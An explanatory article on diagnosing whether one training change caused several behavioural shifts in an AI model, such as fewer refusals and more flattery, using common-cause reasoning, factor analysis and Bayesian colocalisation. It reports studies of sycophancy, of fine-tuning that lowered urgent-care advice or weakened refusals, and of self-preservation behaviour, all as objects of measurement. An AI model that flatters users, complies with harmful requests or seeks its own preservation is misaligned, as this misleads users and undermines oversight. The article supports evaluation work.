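# How to tell whether one change caused several behavioural shifts in an AI model

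## What does it mean to say that one change caused several shifts?

A new version of an AI model usually differs from the old one in several ways. After an update, a chatbot may refuse fewer requests, flatter its users more and write longer answers. Its developers then want to know whether one change caused all of these shifts, or whether the update included several changes that each caused one. Geneticists have worked on a similar problem for over a century. One gene can affect several traits, but neighbouring genes that are inherited together can produce the same pattern.

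### How developers build and change a model

A language model consists of parameters, often billions of numbers, which determine the text it produces for a given input. Training sets those numbers. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in its training or release history.

Developers start with a base model, which has been trained to predict text using a very large collection of it. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as a set of well-written answers. Next, they use preference data, which are records of which answers people liked better, to train a reward model, which scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same sequence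 for ChatGPT, with reward signals from various sources.

Two other components, the system prompt and the sampling settings, do not change the model's parameters. A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Sampling settings control how the software picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. The most familiar setting is temperature, and raising it makes the software pick unlikely words more often.

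OpenAI writes that it often tests many minor adjustments independently, combines them into one updated model and evaluates that model for launch. Each component of such an update that might have caused a shift is a candidate change.

### When a difference counts as a shift

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavioural shift by means of a metric and a threshold. Let B(M) be the score of model M on some behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. A shift occurs between successive checkpoints when

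|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

where ε depends on the metric and the application. In their made-up illustration, a medical chatbot recommends emergency help in 85% of urgent cases. Fine-tuning on medical facts brings the figure to 90%, and a prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning then brings it down to 20%. With ε at 10 points, only the last step is a shift. The threshold has to come before the results, since anyone who picks it afterwards can have as many or as few shifts as they like.

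The list of shifts also depends on what evaluators chose to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard evaluations test only for what their designers had in mind, so they miss unexpected differences between revisions of a model. A developer who finds two shifts may therefore have missed others.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that studying the new model alone cannot explain a shift, because whatever drives its answers may have driven the old model's answers too. In one of their tests, "headache" was the word in a patient's question that most influenced the fine-tuned model's reply, but "mild" was the word whose influence had grown the most compared with the original model. They conclude that the change itself is the thing to explain, and they set out ten requirements for doing so. Three of these bear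 directly on claims about causes.

A placebo control is a second fine-tune that matches the suspect one except for the suspected ingredient. In one experiment, a small Qwen model recommended urgent care on 29.0% of 93 urgent prompts before fine-tuning and 10.8% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. When the same model was fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice, the rate was 36.6%, which was not a statistically significant change from 29.0%, so fine-tuning alone does not account for the fall.

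They also require a causal test, which means altering the suspected factor and checking whether the behaviour changes. Here they used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one model run into another. Copying the original model's values into one late layer of the altered model raised the rate back to 22.6%, and copying in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%. The first intervention only partly restored the rate, so that layer may not account for the whole change.

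The remaining requirement is onset localisation, which means finding when in training the suspected factor first appears and whether that is before or after the behaviour shifts. The team analysed no intermediate checkpoints and lists this as an open item in its report.

Another of their experiments shows how a placebo can help explain two shifts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad medical advice, and its urgent-care rate dropped from 46.2% to 2.2%. The model also lost its sensitivity to an added clause, "but it's probably something serious", which had significantly raised the original model's rate. A placebo model, fine-tuned on creative writing, kept its urgent-care rate (48.4%) but also showed no significant response to the clause. The bad advice therefore explains the drop, but there is no good evidence that it specifically explains the lost sensitivity. Because the intervals are wide,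 the placebo result gives more reason to doubt that the bad advice specifically caused both shifts than to accept a different explanation.

### An invented update, and five structures that could lie behind it

In an invented example, a company releases a new version of its assistant with four candidate changes: new preference data, a new reward model, a new system prompt that asks for a warmer tone, and a higher temperature. The company set the threshold for a behavioural shift at 5 percentage points beforehand. The new version refuses 80% of harmful test requests, down from 92%, and flatters the user in 35% of test conversations, up from 15%. Both differences are behavioural shifts, and at least five causal structures would produce them.

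In the simplest case, a shared cause acts on both behaviours. Suppose the people who rated answers for the new preference data liked both compliance and compliments. Training on their ratings would reduce refusals and increase flattery without either behaviour influencing the other. *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits* (Hackinger and Zeggini, 2017) reviews the genetic counterpart, pleiotropy, in which one place in the genome influences several traits.

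One shift could also cause another. For example, the new data might make the assistant more eager to please, which then makes it give in to harmful requests. In genetics, the *FTO* gene affects osteoarthritis through body mass index. Hackinger and Zeggini note that in such a case, the gene's association with the later trait disappears once the analysis holds the earlier one fixed. By the same logic, two versions of the assistant that are equally eager to please should refuse harmful requests equally often.

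Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) causes harmful compliance. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on sycophantic answers. In some runs they supplied an internal signal for sycophancy during training, so that training would build less sycophancy into the parameters, and removed the signal afterwards. In the smallest model, this cut sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of plainly worded harmful requests also fell, by 7.1 points. In the largest, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusals rose by only 1.7. These results are poor evidence that sycophancy causes harmful compliance.

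The results differed when the same requests came with a suffix of praise, trust or disappointment that urged the model to comply. Under this pressure, ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning lowered refusals by 27.7 points in the largest model, and a selected run with the supplied signal recovered about 95% of the loss. A chain would explain the recovery, but so would a shared cause. Wang and colleagues identified their signal partly from pairs of answers to harmful requests, one compliant and one not, so their intervention may have acted on compliance directly.

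Shifts that appear in the same release can have separate causes. For example, the warmer system prompt may have raised flattery, while the new reward model lowered refusals. Because the company introduced these bundled changes together, comparing the assistant before and after the release can't show which change caused which shift. Geneticists have the same problem with the HLA region on chromosome 6, where genes lie close together and people inherit neighbouring variants as a block. Hackinger and Zeggini report that many diseases are linked to this region and that it was unclear how far they share the same causal variants. Geneticists developed colocalisation, a statistical method for judging whether two traits share a causal variant, to deal with this kind of problem.

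Judging by the results in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), the higher temperature is a weak explanation for the 12-point fall in the company's refusal rate. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs, with the parameters unchanged. The new setting could therefore add noise to the refusal rate, but more inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers had become less coherent.

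A single label can also cover behaviours with different causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint with later training. A company that labels both behaviours "sycophancy" starts its inquiry by treating two behaviours with different origins as one.

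Causes may also be partly shared. For instance, the new preference data might affect both behaviours while the system prompt adds some more flattery. An effect may also appear only when several changes are combined, in which case none of them is the cause by itself. OpenAI suspects that several changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have combined to make the model too flattering.

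Finally, the measurement may have changed while the model stayed the same. Developers commonly use another language model, the judge, to score the answers, and judges get updated too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats each version of a judge as a separate measuring function, whose zero point, weighting of criteria and fineness of scale can change independently. The choice of judge matters even when the text is identical. On the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found unstable verdicts for 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another. If the invented company scores refusals and flattery with the same judge, a new version of that judge could change both figures at once.

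*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a fairly easy way to check whether the judge has changed: the current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of answers that humans have already labelled. The answers never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. The method recognised an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 runs. When the change was a stricter scoring prompt, which also set off the alarm meant to detect a worse product, the method gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs.

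### One cause at which level?

The number of causes depends on how finely one describes them. If the model changed at all, the whole update is trivially one cause, while the single training examples within it may be thousands. It is more useful to count the candidate changes, which fall between these two levels, because a developer can remove and restore them. Even these may overlap. If the company trained its new reward model on its new preference data, both are on the same causal path, so attributing a shift to the data is compatible with attributing it to the reward model.

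Counts at different levels need not agree. One training run can alter many internal features, which are patterns in a model's internal values that researchers associate with a concept. Ciaperoni and colleagues examined the 20 features that changed most after the fine-tune on bad medical advice. Eight had weakened, including features for acute injuries and for confusion, while one for diet and long-term risk had grown stronger. A team reading the training log would count one cause, and a team inspecting the model's internals would count at least 20 differences. Both counts would be correct, though the teams could easily think they disagreed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) try to narrow such lists by searching for the internal directions that differ between two models and cause the new behaviour.

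The opposite mismatch is also possible. Wang and colleagues cite work that traced refusal to a single internal direction, and other work in which very different kinds of fine-tuning data, including data with no harmful content, weakened safety. If those datasets all act on the same direction, someone inspecting the model's internals would find one cause where the training log shows several.

The effect of a change also depends on the model's earlier training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the same kind of refusal training recruited different internal components depending on the mix of tasks in pretraining. With a balanced mix, refusal also spread to unintended cases, apparently because the tasks relied on shared mechanisms. The same dataset might therefore produce one shift in one model and two in another.

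### What the developer does with the answer

The practical question is whether one reversal would repair everything. For the invented update, the five structures give different answers:

| What lies behind the two shifts | What a reversal achieves |
|---|---|
| Shared cause: the preference data affect both behaviours | Retraining without the new data repairs both |
| Chain: the preference data raise flattery, which lowers refusals | Retraining without the new data repairs both, and so would any other cure for flattery |
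| Distinct causes: the system prompt raises flattery, the reward model lowers refusals | Each reversal repairs one behaviour |
| Partly shared causes: the preference data affect both, the system prompt adds flattery | Retraining without the new data repairs refusals and only some of the flattery |
| Changed measurement: a new judge scores both behaviours | The model needs no repair, and restoring the old judge removes both apparent shifts |

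Breeders face the same choice. *Resolving Cattle GWAS Loci*, a review of cattle genetics, explains that breeders may have to accept all the effects of a variant that truly affects several traits, but may be able to separate the effects of variants that merely sit near each other. Similarly, if the system prompt alone raised flattery, the company can reword it and keep whatever the new preference data improved. If the preference data raised flattery, rewording the prompt may hide the flattery for a while and leave refusals unchanged.

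A developer can also skip the diagnosis and restore the previous version, which removes the new version's improvements along with its faults. Developers often choose what to try first based on cost and speed, since a new system prompt takes minutes and retraining can take weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the model's flattery, then on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

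## What can be concluded from shifts that appear together?

When refusals fall and flattery rises in the same release, one might suspect a shared cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out what would justify such a suspicion in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His reasoning depends on how often events occur together over many occasions, but a release happens only once.

### The common-cause principle

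Suppose that two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Under Reichenbach's common-cause principle, either one of the events causes the other, or an earlier event, C, causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists the conditions that C must meet. It has to make each event more probable, and it has to satisfy

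P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given C)

The same equation must hold with "not C" in place of C. Reichenbach called this "screening off". It means that anyone who already knows whether C occurred learns nothing more about B by finding out whether A occurred.

Suppose a developer trains 200 models and gives half of them new preference data (C). A is a fall in refusals and B is a rise in flattery. Each shift has a probability of 0.8 with the new data and 0.1 without it. The expected counts are as follows.

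| | Runs | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the new data | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Without the new data | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All runs | 200 | 90 | 90 | 65 |

Both shifts occur in 65 of the 200 runs, a probability of 0.325. Each occurs in 90 runs, a probability of 0.45, so if they were independent, they would occur together with a probability of only 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. But the correlation disappears within each of the first two rows of the table. Among the runs with the new data, each shift has a probability of 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which matches the 64 runs in which both occur. Among the others, each has a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which matches the one remaining run.

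If A and B had still appeared together within the rows, one shift might have caused the other, or there might have been a second common cause, such as a new reward model used in some of the runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two events have two common causes, holding one of them fixed will generally leave the events correlated.

Screening off doesn't prove that C is a common cause, either. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that some things meet all the conditions without being common causes, and that some common causes don't meet them. Suppose a company notices that its assistant has become too flattering and adds training data to correct this, and the data also happen to lower refusals. The data could screen off flattery from refusals even though they were added in response to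 the flattery and didn't cause it.

### Why two checkpoints are not enough

With only two checkpoints, each of the first two rows of the table would contain a single model. The developer couldn't test for screening off, which requires several models that are alike in C but differ in A and B. The correlation would also be uninformative, because two points always lie on a straight line, so any two scores that both change between two checkpoints have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

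Even with reliable probabilities from many earlier runs, a developer could be wrong about what caused the shifts in a particular release. Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor's probability of falling ill is 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. On a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%. The correlation over many nights is good evidence that tainted food makes both actors ill in general, but it doesn't establish that tainted food was the cause on a particular night.

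Collecting more checkpoints of the same product helps less than one might expect, because successive checkpoints often inherit most of their parameters from the one before and so aren't independent samples. Successive years aren't independent either. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years with high water, although there is no reason to think the two have a common cause. Likewise, if an assistant's answers slowly grow longer over twenty releases while its refusals slowly become rarer, the two series will correlate strongly whatever the causes are.

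Comparing the differences in scores between neighbouring checkpoints, instead of the scores themselves, removes a steady trend of this kind, but it doesn't separate the effects of bundled changes. If new preference data and a new system prompt are always introduced together, holding one constant also holds the other constant, so controlling for either accounts for the correlation between the shifts equally well.

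### One factor or many small causes?

A developer who measures many behaviours in many models can ask whether one hidden variable would explain all the correlations between the behaviours. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. To explain this, he proposed a single hidden variable, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

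In a one-factor model, each score is the sum of two parts: the hidden factor multiplied by a number called the loading, and an error that is independent of everything else. The factor therefore screens off the scores from one another. If the scores and the factor are standardised, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings. With four measures whose loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between the first two is r12 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other correlations follow in the same way, and they can be multiplied in pairs:

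- r12 × r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r13 × r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r14 × r23 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

This equality is Spearman's tetrad condition. It holds because each product contains the same four loadings. If the third and fourth measures also shared a second cause that raised r34 from 0.42 to 0.60, the first product would become 0.432 and the condition would fail.

The test requires at least four measures. Three measures give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so a one-factor model can usually fit perfectly even if it is false. Two measures give only one correlation, so a company that has found only a fall in refusals and a rise in flattery cannot use the test.

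Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, raised a more serious objection in 1916. He pointed out that many small, overlapping causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 small, independent and equally strong causes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. The first test draws on 810 and the second on 640. On average they share 1,000 × 0.81 × 0.64 = 518.4 causes, and their correlation is 518.4 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72. If the third and fourth tests draw on 490 and 360 causes, all six correlations are, on average, the same as they were with Spearman's single factor. The tetrad condition also holds, although no factor is dominant and each of the 1,000 causes accounts for only a tiny part of any correlation.

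*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the dispute in terms of two meanings of *g*. It can mean a statistical regularity, where a single component summarises the scores well, or an actual capacity that causes the scores. Thomson could accept that the regularity exists and still deny that the capacity does.

The individual examples in a training set could plausibly be Thomson's small causes. If they all came from one new dataset, removing it would undo every shift, and it would be reasonable to call that dataset the shared cause. If they were spread across several datasets and a reward model, undoing any one change would have little effect. The correlations between the scores could be the same in both cases.

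### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models since at least 2023, when Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. More recent studies of general ability often find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides performance into several distinct skills, such as general language understanding and long-document comprehension.

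Part of the dominant factor is progress over time. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, accounted for 90% of the variance. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, which reduced the component's share to 77%. This is the same problem as with the Venetian sea levels, but most of the pattern remained after the correction.

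After removing the first component, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as evidence of trade-offs between specialised abilities. The average is weak evidence for that, because the five benchmarks load almost equally on the component, and removing it forces the remainders of each model's scores to add up to roughly zero. If one remainder is high, others have to be low. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −1/4 whether or not there are trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive, such as the two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science, are more interesting than the overall sign.

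Model size could also be the hidden variable. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for size.

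Kearns's results suggest that the scale of the scores is a further explanation. In a version of the analysis that contained no information about size, he rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the bottom and top of each test. The largest factor's share dropped to 41%, and a second factor had 37%. The number of large factors thus depended on the scale, which is a good reason not to read it as a count of causes. Kearns also says that his data are observational and can't support causal claims.

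Refusals and flattery are closer to the behaviours that safety researchers measure, and findings on such behaviours conflict. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours related to alignment. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the next only 7.8%, but self-preservation didn't fit the pattern, since models that scored well on the general factor showed less of it. The study also had fewer models than behaviours, which makes any factor solution less reliable.

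*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) provides a better test because it checks predictions. For each alignment evaluation, the researchers computed the first component from all the other evaluations and used it to predict the models' scores on the one left out. The predictions succeeded, and some weaker common structure remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that correlated with general capability.

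Whether there is a general safety factor seems to depend a good deal on which models and tests researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. The first component changed when the analysts left out models from a single developer, Meta, and they declined to infer a common safety factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.56 between models' abilities on two safety benchmarks, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

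Even if there were one, it would describe differences between models, whereas a developer wants to know what happened when a single model changed. Companies that invest heavily in safety may produce models that refuse harmful requests and also avoid flattery, which would make the two scores correlate across the industry. It wouldn't follow that a dataset that lowers refusals in one company's model also raises flattery. To study that, researchers would have to apply many separate changes to the same model and analyse the resulting shifts.

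### Shifts that begin at the same time

A developer with many checkpoints can also investigate when each shift began. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest finding candidate dates with change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for locating where a series of measurements changes.

One such method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of each score's difference from the average. Suppose an assistant's refusal rates at eight checkpoints are 92, 91, 92, 93, 81, 80, 79 and 80%. The average is 86%, and the running total goes 6, 11, 17, 24, 19, 13, 6, 0. It peaks at the fourth checkpoint, so the method places the shift between the fourth and the fifth. The analyst then shuffles the scores to see how often chance would produce a total that large. The total reaches 24 or −24 only when the four high scores all come first or all come last, which is the case in 1 in 35 of the possible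 orderings.

Shuffling is misleading if the scores drift. Krakauer used CUSUM to find a structural break in benchmark scores in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but he cautions that a gradual trend can look like a sudden change in this test. When a series rises or falls at a constant rate, the running total of deviations from the mean is furthest from zero at the midpoint, so the test places the break there. Two behaviours that drift steadily over the same period for unrelated reasons will therefore appear to have shifted at the same moment.

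Suppose, however, that the shifts are sudden. With 21 checkpoints, there are 20 intervals in which a shift could begin. If each shift were equally likely to begin in any interval, independently of the others, two shifts would begin in the same interval with a probability of 1/20, and three with a probability of 1/400. This low probability does not by itself show that three simultaneous shifts almost certainly have a shared cause.

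The calculation fails because developers don't make changes at random times. If a company made all its substantial changes in 4 of the 20 intervals, and each of those was equally likely to contain any given onset, two unrelated shifts would coincide with a probability of 1/4 and three with a probability of 1/16. If it made them all in one release, every shift would begin with that release, even if each had its own cause. The figure of 1/400 is therefore a reason to reject random timing, but not a reason to favour a shared cause over distinct causes that the company released together.

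A developer who compares many behaviours should also expect some shifts to coincide by chance. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs. If each behaviour shifts once, at a random time, and any two have a 1 in 20 chance of shifting together, then on average about two pairs (45/20) will coincide by chance.

Timing is more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them. If flattery rose three releases before the company introduced its new reward model, the reward model didn't cause that rise. Shifts that start at different times are weaker evidence against a shared cause, because a cause that grows gradually may affect one behaviour sooner than another. For instance, if a company adds more of the same preference data in every release, flattery might change after a small amount and refusals only after a large one.

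### When the measurements create the correlation

All of these methods start from scores, which can have a common cause, such as an automated judge, even when the behaviours don't. Suppose two behaviours vary independently, each with a variance of 1, but the same judge scores both and is harsher on some answers than on others. If this harshness shifts both scores by the same amount and has a variance of 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. This is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, because the judge is a common cause of both scores.

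*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.40 between penalties for sycophancy and penalties for untruthfulness in 8,830 evaluations of Google's Gemini models. One judge produced both scores in a single call, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the lowest possible penalty, which left little variation to analyse. The paper therefore treats the correlation as a pattern within one evaluator, not as independent confirmation that sycophantic answers are less accurate.

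Measuring two behaviours on the same prompts can link their scores even if the judge is perfect. For example, the company with the new assistant might measure flattery on the same harmful requests that it uses to measure refusals. If the assistant never flatters when it refuses but flatters in half of its other replies, a fall in refusals from 92% to 80% would raise flattery from 4% to 10% of all replies. That rise of 6 percentage points would pass the company's threshold of 5, although the assistant is no more inclined to flatter when it does answer.

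Some scores are linked by definition. If a judge sorts every answer into refusal, partial answer or compliance, the three percentages must add up to 100. A fall in refusals must therefore raise at least one of the other two percentages, and looking for a separate cause of that rise would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: when a 2 kg brick breaks in two, the weight of one piece determines the weight of the other.

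A change of output format can move many scores at once. Evaluation software often searches an answer for a particular phrase or a final letter. If a new version of the model writes its final answers differently, and the software fails to recognise 10% of them, accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% will fall to 72%, 54% and 36%, which looks like a broad loss of ability from one cause. The leaderboard that Kearns used avoids this failure by taking the multiple-choice letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every question receives an answer. But he notes that different response formats can lead to different conclusions about a model, and that merely paraphrasing questions can change scores drastically.

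Ciaperoni and colleagues require an aligned comparison, in which both checkpoints are given the same prompts under the same conditions. A developer looking for a shared cause should also measure each behaviour with its own prompts and its own judge, or without a judge if a simple count is enough, as it is for answer length. Reading a sample of the raw answers takes little effort and can catch a formatting problem before anyone looks for its cause in the training data.

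## How does Bayesian colocalisation tell one cause from two?

Geneticists use colocalisation when two traits are associated with the same stretch of the genome and the correlation alone can't show whether they share a cause. In the Bayesian version, the analyst lists every way the candidate genetic variants could have caused the two traits, calculates how well each one fits the data, and adds up the support for each kind of explanation.

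### Why neighbouring variants are hard to separate

A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. In a genome-wide association study, researchers record a very large number of variants in thousands of people and check, one variant at a time, whether people who carry it tend to have a trait such as higher cholesterol. But people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. If one variant raises cholesterol, dozens of neighbours that don't affect it will also be associated with high cholesterol.

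Suppose a second study finds an association between the same region and the activity of a gene in the liver. One variant may affect both the gene's activity and cholesterol, which would suggest that the gene helps control cholesterol. Alternatively, one variant may affect the gene's activity while another, which people tend to inherit with it, affects cholesterol. In that case, the gene may have nothing to do with cholesterol. Researchers often compared plots of the two sets of associations by eye. Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies*, argue that this is not enough, because variants that affect gene activity are so common that accidental overlaps are very likely.

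Analysts can still separate the two explanations if some people carry one variant without its neighbours. In a large enough sample, the variant that affects cholesterol will then usually be more strongly associated with cholesterol than its neighbours are. If the same variant is also the one most strongly associated with the gene's activity, a shared cause becomes more plausible.

### Five hypotheses

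The method of Giambartolomei and colleagues, which they released as software called *coloc*, assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region. A configuration is one complete account of the causes: it names the causal variant for trait 1, if there is one, and the causal variant for trait 2, if there is one. Every configuration belongs to one of five hypotheses:

- H0: no variant in the region affects either trait.
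- H1: a variant affects trait 1, and none affects trait 2.
- H2: a variant affects trait 2, and none affects trait 1.
- H3: both traits have a causal variant, and the two variants are different.
- H4: one variant affects both traits.

In the invented update, the four candidate changes take the place of the variants, the fall in refusals is trait 1 and the rise in flattery is trait 2. There are 25 configurations. One belongs to H0, four each to H1, H2 and H4, and twelve to H3. H3 has twelve because any of the four changes could have lowered refusals while any of the other three raised flattery.

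### From an estimated effect to a Bayes factor

The calculation needs data in which the changes vary separately. Suppose the company trained and tested its assistant many times, switching each of the four changes on or off independently. It measured refusals in one set of runs and flattery in another, as geneticists often measure their two traits in different groups of people. On average, the refusal rate was 12 percentage points lower in runs with the new preference data than in runs without it, with a standard error of 3 points.

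The next step is to turn this estimate into a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the change has an effect, divided by their probability if it has none. Giambartolomei and colleagues use an approximation by the statistician Jon Wakefield:

BF = √(1 − r) × exp(r × z² / 2), with r = W / (V + W) and z = β̂ / √V

The symbols have the following meanings:

- β̂ is the estimated effect, here 12 points.
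- V is the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, here 3² = 9.
- z is the estimated effect in units of its standard error, here 12 / 3 = 4.
- W is the variance the analyst expects among true effects when there is one. Here it is 27, so a typical effect would be about 5 points (√27 ≈ 5.2) in either direction.
- r is the expected variance of true effects as a share of the total variance, here 27 / 36 = 0.75. It approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more precise.
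- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

For the preference data and refusals, the Bayes factor is √0.25 × exp(0.75 × 16 / 2) = 0.5 × e⁶, or about 200. A fall of this size is roughly 200 times more probable if the preference data affect refusals than if they don't.

The formula compares two bell curves. If the change has no effect, estimates from repeated experiments will scatter around zero with variance V. If it has an effect of unknown size, they will scatter with the larger variance V + W, because the true effect varies as well as the error. The Bayes factor is the height of the wider curve at the observed estimate divided by the height of the narrower one. The narrower curve is higher near zero, so an estimate of exactly zero gives a Bayes factor of 0.5, which is mild evidence against an effect. The wider curve is higher further out, but an estimate of two standard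 errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a Bayes factor of only 2.2.

In the preprint of the same paper, Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2013) printed the formula upside down, so that large values favour no association. The source code of *coloc*, by Giambartolomei and Wallace, has the version above.

### Adding up the configurations

Each configuration now receives a Bayes factor of its own, which compares it with H0. If only one trait has a cause, this is the Bayes factor of the variant in question. If both traits do, it is the product of two Bayes factors, one for each trait, since the evidence comes from separate samples. The analyst adds up the configurations that belong to each hypothesis and multiplies the sum by the prior odds, which express how plausible such a configuration was before the data came in:

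- H0: 1
- H1: p₁ × the sum of all the Bayes factors for trait 1
- H2: p₂ × the sum of all the Bayes factors for trait 2
- H3: p₁ × p₂ × the sum, over all pairs of different variants, of one variant's Bayes factor for trait 1 times the other's for trait 2
- H4: p₁₂ × the sum, over all variants, of the variant's Bayes factor for trait 1 times its Bayes factor for trait 2

Here p₁ is the prior probability that a given variant affects only trait 1, p₂ that it affects only trait 2, and p₁₂ that it affects both. Strictly, each should be divided by the probability that the variant affects neither. In genetics that probability is so close to 1 that the division makes no difference. With only four candidates the division would matter, so the worked example uses odds throughout.

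The analyst divides each of the five results by their total to get the posterior probabilities. Assuming one causal variant per trait keeps the arithmetic this simple and means the analyst doesn't need to know how strongly the variants are correlated. Giambartolomei and colleagues took about seven minutes on a laptop to compare a lipid study with liver data across the whole genome.

The main analysis uses 1 in 10,000 for p₁ and p₂ and 1 in a million for p₁₂, so roughly 1 in 100 of the variants that affect one trait would also affect the other. In a region with 1,000 variants, these values make distinct causes (H3) about ten times as likely as a shared cause (H4) before any data are considered. Each pair of distinct causes has a prior of only p₁ × p₂, or 1 in 100 million, but there are 999,000 such pairs and only 1,000 possible shared causes. The prior odds are therefore about 0.01 for H3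 and 0.001 for H4.

### The invented update, worked through

Suppose the company's runs produced these Bayes factors:

| | Preference data | Reward model | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusals | 200 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in flattery | 150 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The company gives each change a prior probability of 0.1 of affecting only refusals, 0.1 of affecting only flattery and 0.02 of affecting both. So if a change affects refusals, the company puts the chance that it also affects flattery at 1 in 6 (0.02 / 0.12).

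The sums for H1 and H2 are straightforward:

- H1: 200 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 204
- H2: 150 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 155

For H4, the company multiplies the two numbers in each column of the table and adds the results:

(200 × 150) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 30,008

For H3, it multiplies each change's Bayes factor for refusals by the other three changes' Bayes factors for flattery:

- Preference data lowered refusals: 200 × (1 + 3 + 1) = 1,000
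- Reward model lowered refusals: 1 × (150 + 3 + 1) = 154
- System prompt lowered refusals: 2 × (150 + 1 + 1) = 304
- Temperature lowered refusals: 1 × (150 + 1 + 3) = 154

These add up to 1,612. As a shortcut, the software multiplies the two totals and subtracts the sum for H4, which gives 204 × 155 − 30,008 = 1,612.

| Hypothesis | Sum of Bayes factors | Prior odds | Product | Posterior probability |
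|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0: neither shift has a cause among the four | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| H1: only refusals | 204 | 0.1 | 20.40 | 0.031 |
| H2: only flattery | 155 | 0.1 | 15.50 | 0.024 |
| H3: distinct causes | 1,612 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 16.12 | 0.025 |
| H4: shared cause | 30,008 | 0.02 | 600.16 | 0.919 |
| Total | | | 653.18 | 1 |

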